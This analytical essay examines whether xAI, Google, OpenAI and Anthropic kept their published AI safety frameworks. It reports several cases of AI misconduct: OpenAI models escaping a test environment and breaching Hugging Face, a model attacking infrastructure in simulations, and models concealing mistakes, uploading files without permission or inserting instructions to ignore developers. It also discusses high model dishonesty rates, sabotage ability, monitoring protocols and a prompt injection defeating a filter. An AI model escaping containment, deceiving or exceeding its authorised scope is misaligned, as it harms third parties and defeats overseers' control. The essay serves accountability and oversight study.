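xAI released Grok 4.1 in two versions in November 2025. Its model card gives a dishonesty rate of 49% for the version that reasons before answering and 46% for the version that answers directly, compared with 43% for Grok 4. Gallagher mistakenly calls the 49% an honesty rate. By the card's formula, the honesty score was 51%. The mistake matters because a model that was honest 49% of the time would have had a dishonesty rate of 51%, which would have exceeded xAI's limit.

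The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* correctly reported from the table that deception had risen since Grok 4. xAI's own text is confusing because it states that honesty training "drops the rate at which Grok 4.1 lies". That may be true of Grok 4.1 before and after the training, but the card does not report that comparison, and the rate did not drop from Grok 4 to Grok 4.1.

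A score of 49% is only weak evidence that xAI adjusted its model until it passed. Doing so would probably have produced a score just under the limit, but xAI might have scored the same without any adjustment, since its recent models had scored 43% and 47%. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 60% of companies that tune their models to this limit would score between 45% and 50%, and that 40% of companies in xAI's position would do so without tuning. A score in that range would then be 1.5 times as likely with tuning as without it, so an observer who had put the chance of tuning at 50% should raise it to 60%.

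The score is also poor evidence of good faith. xAI published the limit on the same day as Grok 4's model card, so it probably knew that its best model would pass by seven points. Passing such a lenient limit shows little about whether the company would have delayed a launch.

Scores from many releases would be better evidence. If a company's scores clustered just below a limit, with very few just above it, manipulation would be the obvious explanation. xAI's scores do not show this pattern. Two were far over the limit, and it released the models anyway. This makes gaming less likely, but for the unflattering reason that a company has no need to game a limit that does not stop its launches.

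#### Making a borderline score more informative

xAI published no confidence interval, but the number of questions gives a rough one. For a rate p measured on n questions, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.49 × 0.51/1000) ≈ 0.016

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval of about 46% to 52%, so the model's rate over all questions of this kind could well be above the limit. A stricter rule would require the top of the interval to be below 50%, which would take a score of 46.9% or less. Grok 4 and the direct version of Grok 4.1 would have passed under that rule, and the reasoning version would have failed. The evidence that the reasoning version lies more than Grok 4 is stronger than the evidence that it meets the limit, because the six-point rise is about 2.7 times its standard error, while the one-point margin under the limit is less than one standard error.

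Repeated runs guard against a lucky result if the company reports all of them. A model with a true rate of 51% has about a one in four chance of scoring under 50% on 1,000 fresh questions. A company that ran five such tests and published only the best would pass about three times in four. Scores vary less when the company reuses the same questions, but the company can also choose among versions of the model. xAI served preliminary builds of Grok 4.1 to a growing share of its users in the first half of November, before it published the card.

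The company can also choose among prompts. xAI tested Grok 4.1 with its production system prompt, the standing instructions it gives the model. According to xAI's framework, these instructions tell models not to deceive users. Rewording them could change the score without changing the model. The remedy is to set the prompt, the number of runs and the method of combining their results before testing starts.

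MASK is a public benchmark, so a developer could train a model on its questions and lower the score without making the model more honest elsewhere. A held-out test, on questions the company has never seen, would help detect this. If a model lied on 49% of the public questions and 65% of the hidden ones, it would probably have learned the test. If the two rates matched, the charge of gaming would be much weaker. But neither a held-out test nor more careful statistics would answer AI Lab Watch's objection that MASK measures the wrong thing.

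xAI's other limit shows how much depends on conditions that a framework leaves unstated. The Grok 4.1 card reports that the company's input filter missed 3% of restricted biology questions, comfortably within one in twenty. When testers added a prompt injection, a piece of text meant to trick the system, the filter missed 20%. The framework does not specify whether the limit applies under attack. The comparison is also inexact, since the model may refuse a question that the filter lets through.

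### How the limit disappeared

In December 2025 xAI (2025) rewrote its framework to comply with California's SB 53 and kept the MASK limit word for word. But xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives a dishonesty rate of 27% on "a modified version" of MASK without explaining the modification. The figure beside it for Grok 4 is still 43%, so readers cannot tell whether xAI tested Grok 4 again or copied the old score. The limit also applied to the mode in which several agents work together, but xAI reported no score for that mode because the test interferes with the agents' instructions.

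On 30 June 2026 xAI (2026) replaced its framework again, this time dropping the honesty limit. The new text contains no numerical thresholds. xAI now commits to proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, and its final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". It commits to a full risk assessment at least once a year and "may" also run smaller evaluations at certain points, including when it releases an updated model.

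Grok 4.5 followed in early July, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* reports a dishonesty rate of 0.67% on a test called MASK-Rectified, which no longer counts obvious role-play as lying. xAI treats the result as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". xAI corrected its MASK result for Grok 4.6 five days after the model's August release, and the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) now gives a rate of 1.90%. The card also reports that the model scores below the framework's safety thresholds for dangerous knowledge, but the June framework does not state those thresholds.

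| Model | Published dishonesty rate | Test | Limit at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% | MASK | None yet |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | MASK | Under 50% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 47% with reasoning, 63% without | MASK | Under 50% |
| Grok 4.1 | 49% with reasoning, 46% without | MASK | Under 50% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | Modified MASK | Under 50% |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.67% | MASK-Rectified | None |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.90% | MASK-Rectified | None |

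The fall from 49% to 0.67% comes partly from the new scoring rule and may partly reflect real improvement, so it does not mean that xAI's models became seventy times less deceptive. xAI has a reasonable case for the rule, because a model told to play a salesman is arguably acting when it makes false sales claims. But xAI also decides what counts as obvious role-play. A score on the original test would have let outsiders separate the improvement from the change in scoring, but neither card includes one.

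The June framework gives no specific reason for removing the limit. No known result forced xAI to remove it, since the company's latest published score at the time was 27%. The framework borrows much of its terminology from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which suggests that xAI was rewriting the document for regulators, though this is a guess.

### Google's Deep Think update

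Google's framework, as Gallagher quotes it, commits the company to evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". This wording can cover gains that nobody foresaw, but it leaves Google to decide which performance increases are material.

Google had already faced criticism over the timing of its safety reports. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, then published one about three weeks later. It defended the delay by saying the March release was experimental. The delay was a breach if the duty to report began when the public could first use the model, but not if it began only at the full launch.

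The dispute over Deep Think, a Gemini 3 mode for difficult reasoning, concerns the duty to test. On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated version that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of symbolic reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project, a group that tracks companies' safety policies, asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When asked again, Google added that it had run further safety evaluations and that these showed the launch was safe. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed a week later, with its own model card. This account comes from Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, the group that made the accusation.

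The scores, the replies and the later card in that account are on record. Gallagher infers from them that the updated Deep Think was already running on a new model, and that the public used it for seven days while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor. The sequence fits this explanation well, but release dates alone cannot show which model was running the week before.

Part of the rise in the score may come from a way of reasoning that users already had, because the 31.1% belongs to Gemini 3 Pro and not to the previous version of Deep Think. The quoted trigger refers to performance in general, though Google could argue that a gain on ARC-AGI-2 is no sign of greater danger, since the benchmark does not test knowledge of biology or hacking. One reason to re-test is to find out whether a broad gain in reasoning carries over to dangerous tasks.

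Even if Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, as Google claims, the duty to re-test could still apply, because a mode that gets far better results from an old model can meet the trigger just as a new model can. Google also claims to have run additional evaluations. These might satisfy the duty, because the duty Gallagher quotes is to evaluate, and her question to Google was about publication. But in the sentence she quotes, Google does not identify the dangers it tested for, the version it tested or the dates. It is also a little odd that Google ran new evaluations if the old ones applied, although it may just have been cautious.

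Knowing when Google ran the tests in the Gemini 3.1 Pro card would resolve most of this. If it ran them before 12 February, on the model behind Deep Think, it had done the work and was only late in publishing it. If it ran them afterwards and had no other adequate tests, it launched Deep Think before testing it adequately, and the duty to re-test did not affect the launch.

### Numbers and words

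xAI's number let an outsider find the failure by comparing two public documents. No such comparison can establish whether an increase is "material", and a dispute over the wording of OpenAI's framework in the same month was just as hard to settle from outside. The weakness of the number was its dependence on one test, which xAI changed before it abandoned the limit. Google's wording does not depend on any particular benchmark. xAI's current framework resembles Google's in relying on judgment, but it is weaker on re-testing, because the company only "may" evaluate an updated model.

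xAI and Google both defended themselves by citing the type of release, which the company itself chooses. xAI pointed out that its model was for coding, and Google that one release was experimental and another ran on an older model. A framework could prevent this defence by defining deployment as any release to users outside the company. It could also require that if a new version gained, say, ten points on any of several listed benchmarks, the company re-test it before release or publish its reasons for not doing so. If ARC-AGI-2 had been on the list, a ten-point gain over the previous version of Deep Think would have triggered the rule whichever model it ran on. The rule would have made less difference for Grok Code Fast 1, because xAI had already tested that model, seen the result and released it.

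## OpenAI's safeguards for high-risk models

On 5 February 2026, a week before Google updated Deep Think, OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project soon made a similar complaint about OpenAI, claiming that it had left out safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the requirement did not apply. In July, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, and critics asked whether the framework now obliged OpenAI to stop developing them. xAI and Google had gone ahead with the launches that critics questioned, but OpenAI paused some of its training that summer. It is hard to tell whether the framework had anything to do with the pause.

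### The High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It deals only with severe harm, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people, or economic losses of hundreds of billions of dollars. Each kind of capability has two levels, High and Critical.

OpenAI classes a model as High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the search for exploitable flaws. OpenAI must then guard the model against theft and have safeguards against misuse before releasing it to customers. For large-scale internal deployment, it must also have "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment". Misalignment means that the model acts against its developers' intentions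 without any malicious user. The internal requirement makes sense because OpenAI's staff use new models before and after launch, and a model that is good at hacking might get around the controls meant to contain it.

A model reaches the Critical level if it meets either of two tests. It meets the first if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems and develop working exploits for them. It meets the second if, given only a broad goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking a well-defended target and carry it out from start to finish. If a model meets either test, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

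The framework requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, so OpenAI could not resume work just by writing that standard down, although the passage on the halt, read literally, would allow it. Under the simpler rule in the first version of the framework, from December 2023, OpenAI would continue developing a model only if its risk score was "high" or below after safeguards. The 2025 version gives detailed security practices for High models but none for Critical ones. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical.

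The company also controls most of the process. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of an internal Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can act without the group. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI judges whether a commitment's trigger has been met, defines much of the duty that follows, and assesses the evidence that it has done enough to fulfil that duty.

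OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which introduced this version, described the levels as "two clear thresholds that map to specific operational commitments". An outside commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, concluded that the framework was not much of a commitment and that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. It also observed that cybersecurity was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment, which became the subject of the dispute in February.

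### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the first model that the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three sets of cyber tests. In one set, it completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for the previous coding model.

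To meet its duty to prevent misuse, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, added a monitoring system and restricted access for some users. Testers spent 3,526 hours attacking the monitor and found six universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that work across a range of forbidden requests. The UK's AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI decided that these results should not block the launch, but it published them, so outsiders can dispute that decision using the evidence.

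The system card contains no comparable case for the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of its coding models for five months, but the monitoring was asynchronous, so it could not reliably stop a harmful action in time. A Safeguards Report describes the protections for a model and how well they work, and OpenAI acknowledged that this monitoring would not be adequate for one on internal deployment. In a note, OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the intended meaning was that High cyber capability requires these safeguards only "in conjunction with" *long-range autonomy*, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability.

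*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project rejected this reading and said OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. The accusation had legal weight because California's SB 53 had required large developers to follow their published frameworks since January. OpenAI told Nolan it was confident that it had complied with the law, and the state's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The accusation is distinct from the question of whether OpenAI's separate SB 53 document omits risk tiers.

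| Question | Framework, April 2025 | System card, February 2026 | The Midas Project | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the misalignment safeguards? | The duty names High cyber capability and large-scale internal deployment; the description of the risk mentions autonomy | High cyber capability together with long-range autonomy | High cyber capability is enough | The model must have both |
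| Was the model autonomous enough? | No measurable threshold | No evidence that it was, but no robust test either | OpenAI cannot show that it was not, since a weaker predecessor already led autonomy benchmarks | Proxy tests and internal experts found that it was not |
| Were the safeguards in place? | Required for large-scale internal deployment | Asynchronous monitoring, not adequate for a Safeguards Report | No | Not required for this model |

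OpenAI's reading has some basis in the text. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the framework, in a column that describes how a High cyber model could cause severe harm. The duty is in the next column, and it is reasonable to read a duty in light of the risk it addresses. A separate table of less mature risks also lists a misalignment safeguards report as a "potential response" to long-range autonomy in a High model. That entry would add little for cybersecurity if every High model already needed such safeguards.

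But an appendix to the framework strongly suggests that the duty also covers models that cannot act autonomously. It lists the claims that OpenAI can use to show that its misalignment safeguards are sufficient, and one of them is "Lack of Autonomous Capability". So OpenAI can satisfy the duty by showing that a model cannot act autonomously. The claim would be of little use if the duty applied only to autonomous models. The Midas Project's reading is therefore better, although the text should be clearer. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the text was not ambiguous at all.

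The appendix also lists evaluations of long-range autonomy as the evidence for a claim that a model lacks autonomy. OpenAI had no robust evaluations of this kind and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, which tests work in a computer's command line. So even if OpenAI's reading is right, it had only weak evidence that the model lacked the autonomy on which the duty depends.

Other results in the system card conflict. OpenAI's account of the simulated attacks suggests "improved long-horizon autonomy", and a US government testing centre saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. But the model solved none of the challenges in an outside test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that the model rarely acted covertly but was much better at sabotage than its predecessors. Apollo warned that such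 gains may weaken safety arguments based on what a model cannot do.

OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but treated it as lacking long-range autonomy because nobody had demonstrated this capability. Treating autonomy with the same caution would have triggered the safeguards on either reading.

The timing also counts against OpenAI. *Strengthening cyber resilience* had already announced that OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach High, so the company could have corrected the wording before one did. Instead, it published its clarification in the same document that announced the first High model. The misreading may have been an honest drafting error that staff discovered only while preparing the launch. An internal memo dated before the tests would be good evidence of that, but nobody outside OpenAI has seen one.

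### Whether the July models were Critical

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, and the other was a more capable model that OpenAI had not released.

The incident revived the February argument. The models reportedly operated independently for days (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its own red lines*). That would seem to show long-range autonomy in a High model, the combination that OpenAI had said would trigger the misalignment safeguards. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where those safeguards were.

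OpenAI could still argue that an evaluation is not a "large-scale internal deployment", a phrase that the framework does not define. Its later statements make this defence plausible but not very reassuring. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had not covered every run in which a model used tools. It had concentrated on internal deployments and major training runs, which it considered the riskiest. OpenAI also believes, based on later tests, that the safeguards in its public products at the time would have prevented the breach. If so, the company already had adequate protection but had not applied it where the models escaped. OpenAI could have fully met a duty limited to deployments without preventing the breach, which would make this a means–ends gap.

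Whether either model was Critical mattered more, because a Critical rating would have triggered the halt. Johnston thought a plain reading of the framework implied that at least one was. He also saw a possible argument against this, because the exploits in the breach may not have covered "all severity levels". One attack also would not easily prove that a model could compromise "many" critical systems. The second test for Critical fits the breach better, because a single attack can be enough. Whether the breach met it depends on how well defended the targets were, how new the strategy was and how much guidance the models had.

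OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the level. In August it said that GPT-5.6 Sol had been assessed as High, and in September it said that a different model, GPT-6 Astra, was the first it had designated Critical. OpenAI had therefore not designated the unreleased July model Critical, so by its own judgment the promise to halt had not yet applied. It has not explained that judgment. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if the incident did not cross the threshold, OpenAI needed to say much more about how the threshold works.

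### What OpenAI paused

Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It soon restored a more restricted way of running code, then reviewed each type of work separately. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks, on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer, while smaller runs continued.

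Astra was not involved in the breach. OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could no longer rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements. It also extended monitoring to all uses of Astra as an agent, including training and evaluation.

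OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. Four days later, it designated Astra Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026), after the model had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the public version would come soon, but that OpenAI would not give a date. Only a small group of testers would initially be able to use Astra for advanced security work.

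| Date in 2026 | Trigger | Required act | Recorded act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High | Security controls, misuse safeguards and, on the Midas Project's reading, misalignment safeguards for large internal deployments | OpenAI reports misuse safeguards and says the misalignment duty does not apply |
| July | Models breach Hugging Face | High safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol; a halt if OpenAI judges either model Critical | OpenAI pauses risky research work and, for two weeks, some training |
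| 7 August | OpenAI cannot rule out that Astra is Critical | Extra safeguards during development; a halt if this counts as reaching Critical | OpenAI pauses Astra work that falls short of its new controls |
| 28 August | No new trigger | Sufficient safeguards during development if the model is Critical | OpenAI restarts its largest training run under new requirements |
| 1 September | OpenAI designates Astra Critical | A halt until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard; sufficient safeguards for development and release | OpenAI judges the safeguards sufficient and plans a restricted release |
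| 28 September (press report) | GPT-6.1 Astra does not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests | Sufficient safeguards before release | OpenAI shelves the public release planned for October |

Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt depends on when the duty began. If it began with the formal designation on 1 September, the promise probably stopped no work, because OpenAI declared the safeguards sufficient that day and had already restarted the large run. If it began on 7 August, OpenAI should have stopped developing Astra until it had a Critical standard, but it stopped only part of the work. The earlier date has a precedent, because in February "cannot rule out" was enough for OpenAI to treat a model as High.

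OpenAI's best answer is that the promise allows development to continue once it has specified the necessary controls, and that it had done so by 7 August. The announcement that day listed stricter controls, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection of the model's weights. The framework also requires extra safeguards for a model that OpenAI merely expects to become Critical, and the company added several.

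However, OpenAI has not published a Critical standard that would let outsiders judge whether those controls were enough. *Path to Astra* sets out two aims, preventing malicious users from carrying out serious attacks and containing a model that acts without authorisation. It gives some test results but no pass mark. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, yet Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was still under way. Without the standard's text and adoption date, outsiders cannot tell whether it constrained the work or whether OpenAI wrote it to fit work it had already decided to continue.

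### Evidence of real compliance

OpenAI reported that the pauses caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitored. A company that only wanted to comply on paper would have had little reason to accept these burdens.

Still, the two-week pause is limited evidence that OpenAI was complying with its framework, because its models had just broken into another company and almost any developer would have wanted to secure its systems before continuing. Suppose 90% of real compliers and 70% of nominal ones would pause some training after such an incident. Seeing the pause would then raise an observer's estimate of the probability of real compliance from 50% to only 56%. OpenAI presented the pause as a response to both the breach and the early evidence about Astra, so it is hard to attribute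 it to the framework alone.

The measures of 7 August are better evidence of a real commitment, even though they stopped less work. OpenAI explicitly tied them to the Critical level and took them because of test results, before Astra had caused any known harm. Staff could not continue some of their work until it met the new requirements, although this fell short of the full halt that a strict reader would have expected.

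OpenAI's decision to shelve a release may be better evidence still. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had abandoned plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. If the report is accurate, an unfavourable safety result changed a launch decision. The best evidence for distinguishing real from nominal compliance would be a dated record of a delay over a failed safeguard, and this comes close. But a model that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, and OpenAI had its reputation to consider after a summer of incidents. The test scores, the score required for release and the minutes of the decision would show how much each reason mattered.

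The duty to protect against misalignment also had more effect by August than it had in February. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is much closer to a working safeguard than the asynchronous monitoring OpenAI described in February. The change does not show that OpenAI complied in February, and the breach may have prompted it more than the framework did.

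OpenAI also tested whether the models would repeat the behaviour that led to the breach. In a simulation without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test, ran it and chose which results to publish. A model might also behave well in this situation because its training covered similar ones.

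Several facts that would settle these questions remain private. OpenAI has not disclosed why it did not designate the unreleased July model Critical, or whether it ever completed a misalignment Safeguards Report for GPT-5.6 Sol's internal use. It has not given the exact dates of the two-week pause or said how much of its training continued. Outsiders also do not know what the Safety Advisory Group recommended at each stage or whether OpenAI's leadership accepted it. The framework requires OpenAI to document the group's decisions and reasoning, so at least some of these records should exist. Outside investigators have examined the July incident, which is a narrower task than checking the company's decisions against its framework.

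### Deadlines for disclosing incidents

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* announced a procedure for disclosing cases of misalignment, and OpenAI published its first six reports. In one, the summaries a model wrote of its own work included instructions to ignore its developers. In others, models had concealed mistakes or uploaded files to public websites without permission. Axios covered the announcement in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

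Any employee can now flag a suspected incident to OpenAI's safety and alignment teams. The company's senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether it needs further investigation, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Each case then goes into one of three tracks. Gulf News's *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations have no fixed deadline. Asianet Newsable, relaying Axios, reports that OpenAI "will" publish within the six- and twelve-day deadlines, which is a firmer commitment than an aim.

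The first reports were much slower, but they do not count as missed deadlines because the procedure did not yet exist. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists when OpenAI discovered several of the incidents. OpenAI discovered the altered summaries on 9 August, so publication took 38 days, or 27 business days allowing for a public holiday. Reports on incidents discovered on 9 July and 25 May took 69 and 114 days. One of the six incidents happened as early as October 2025.

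If OpenAI continues to publish discovery dates, outsiders can count the days between discovery and publication. To tell whether OpenAI met a deadline, they also need to know which track it chose and what event started the count. If the count starts only when OpenAI classifies the case, it leaves out any earlier delay. OpenAI could also move a difficult case to the track without a deadline. This would often be justified, especially when another company needs time to repair its systems, but it would also be the easiest way to avoid an embarrassing deadline.

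Cases that OpenAI never publishes are harder to check. The procedure does not require the company to disclose every incident, and the public cannot count those that employees flagged but managers rejected. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, Reuters had reported that OpenAI's leadership knew of an earlier incident for weeks and kept it hidden. OpenAI considered it more like a research finding than a security incident. In Gizmodo's *OpenAI says it wants to create a standard for revealing AI alignment failures*, the company denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. Reuters' sources included outside researchers, but they would have been much less likely to find an incident that stayed inside OpenAI's systems.

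OpenAI maintained that there was no clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web points out that OpenAI had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gives a company five days from becoming aware of a serious cybersecurity breach to report it, and fifteen days for certain other serious harms. OpenAI could make its own deadlines easier to check by also counting from when it becomes aware of an incident and by publishing a numbered log of every flagged case, with its track and the dates of discovery, classification and publication. Sensitive entries could omit the details. Outsiders would still have to trust that the log was complete, unless someone independent could compare it with employees' original reports.

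## Anthropic's promise to pause

OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level is a type of commitment that Anthropic introduced in 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first company safety framework. Under the policy's central *if-then commitment*, Anthropic would pause training or withhold a model if the model became dangerous enough to need certain protections before they were ready. In February 2026 the company replaced this with a promise that depends on its competitors. Anthropic published the change and its reasons, so it revised the commitment rather than breaching it. Critics still took the change as a sign that the original promise had never been worth much.

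### The promise before 2026

The 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with protections for each. Version 2.0, from October 2024, used the term for the protections themselves and introduced capability thresholds. For example, a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons needed ASL-3 protections against misuse and theft. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes version 2.0 in its changelog as maintaining the company's commitment not to train or deploy models "unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

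The same revision made the trigger less exact. Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance and instead required its staff to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It explained that fixed tests could miss new risks or set off the trigger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the Board to approve each one first. These are good reasons, but outsiders could no longer compare a score with a pass mark, as they could with xAI's honesty limit.

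Anthropic also reviewed its first year under the policy. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists four shortfalls:

- It finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy tests without updating the policy, which an ambiguous clause might have required.
- Some tests left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as taking the best of several attempts or asking the model to reason step by step.
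- The tests in one domain were not designed to provide the safety margin that the policy called for, which allowed for a sixfold increase in scale.

The missing techniques matter most, because weak testing can let a company technically keep its promise while releasing a model that should have triggered a pause. Anthropic considered a large underestimate unlikely and began tracking such gaps. Anthropic addressed the other three shortfalls at least partly by changing the rule. It extended the testing interval to six months, resolved the ambiguity about tasks, and noted in the policy that it could not yet predict safety margins with confidence.

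Changing the rule was not necessarily evasive, since a deadline that forces staff to rush their tests should be changed. Anthropic also volunteered faults that outsiders would have struggled to find, which a company interested only in appearances had little reason to do. But Anthropic judged that all four faults posed minimal risk, which made them easy to admit, so the review is weak evidence of how the company would report a serious failure.

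### The footnote on insiders

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4. It changed a footnote about which thieves the security standard had to stop. The earlier footnote explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees who work, willingly or under pressure, for a capable government. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. A skilled engineer who stole model weights for private gain, with no government involved, now fell outside the standard.

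Anthropic calls this a minor revision. The entry on its policy page gives no reason for the change and refers readers to the changelog. The company may have noticed while checking its readiness that the footnote was stricter than anyone had intended. Or it may have found that it could not meet the standard in time and narrowed it to avoid a delay. The timing fits both explanations. A dated readiness assessment would help distinguish them, particularly if it showed when the security team first considered the insider requirement and whether the team expected to meet it.

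Anthropic published the change before activation, so outsiders could at least see which standard applied. Still, a company that relaxes a requirement a week before it first has to meet it should give a longer explanation than this. Version 3.0 brought back protection against insiders in a stronger form that covers even the chief executive, but only as a recommendation to the whole industry for much more capable models. Anthropic's own plan for such models includes monitoring its staff for security threats, but the company doesn't guarantee that this will be enough.

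### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's promises to delay are in an appendix about competitors. They apply only to *highly capable* models, meaning those that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. The working test is whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

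| Part of the commitment | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model reaches a capability threshold | Anthropic has a highly capable model, and either it has a clear lead or all competitors with such models have strong protections |
| Duty | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Delay until there is a strong safety argument, if Anthropic leads, or until its protections match its competitors' |
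| Evidence | Tests against thresholds, with key materials published | Risk Reports every three to six months |
| Consequence of failure | No outside penalty in the policy | No outside penalty; Anthropic tells the Board of confirmed violations that pose a material safety risk |
| Revision | Anthropic may revise the policy | The same, with the Board's approval |

Suppose Anthropic builds a highly capable model and a competitor with weak protections is close behind. Neither promise to delay applies, because Anthropic does not have a clear lead and not all its competitors are well protected. A race would be most dangerous in this situation, which is probably also the most likely one, since several companies release models of similar ability within months of each other. Anthropic makes a third promise, to adopt a competitor's better protection when it is affordable, but says it will "not necessarily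 delay".

Uncertainty also makes a pause less likely. Anthropic's promise to delay applies only if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon catch up, or "strong evidence" that all competitors are safe. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell and will have to use its judgment. Under the old policy, its staff had to argue that a model was far from dangerous, so uncertainty about the model favoured more protection.

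The appendix contains no promise to delay a model that could help make new biological weapons but is not highly capable. Anthropic does commit to protecting such a model at least as strongly as ASL-3 requires, whatever its competitors do. Its recommendation to the industry is stricter and would probably mean security close to SL4, a level the RAND research institute defined with attacks by leading states in mind. So version 3.0 still sets a minimum level of protection, but one below what Anthropic estimates would keep the risk low.

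The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. If they rely heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risks other companies already create, they also need approval from the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission. The approval requirement is a real constraint on the argument a company in a race would find most tempting, but both bodies are part of Anthropic's own governance.

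By July 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect, the company had revised the new policy four times. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, which permits a pause but does not require one. It also specified that the test for a highly capable model was doubling overall progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. Anthropic said neither change significantly altered the policy's substance. But progress also depends on computing power, so doubling researchers' productivity would probably less than double progress. Anthropic chose the reading of the test that a model is likely to meet later.

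### The argument about competitors

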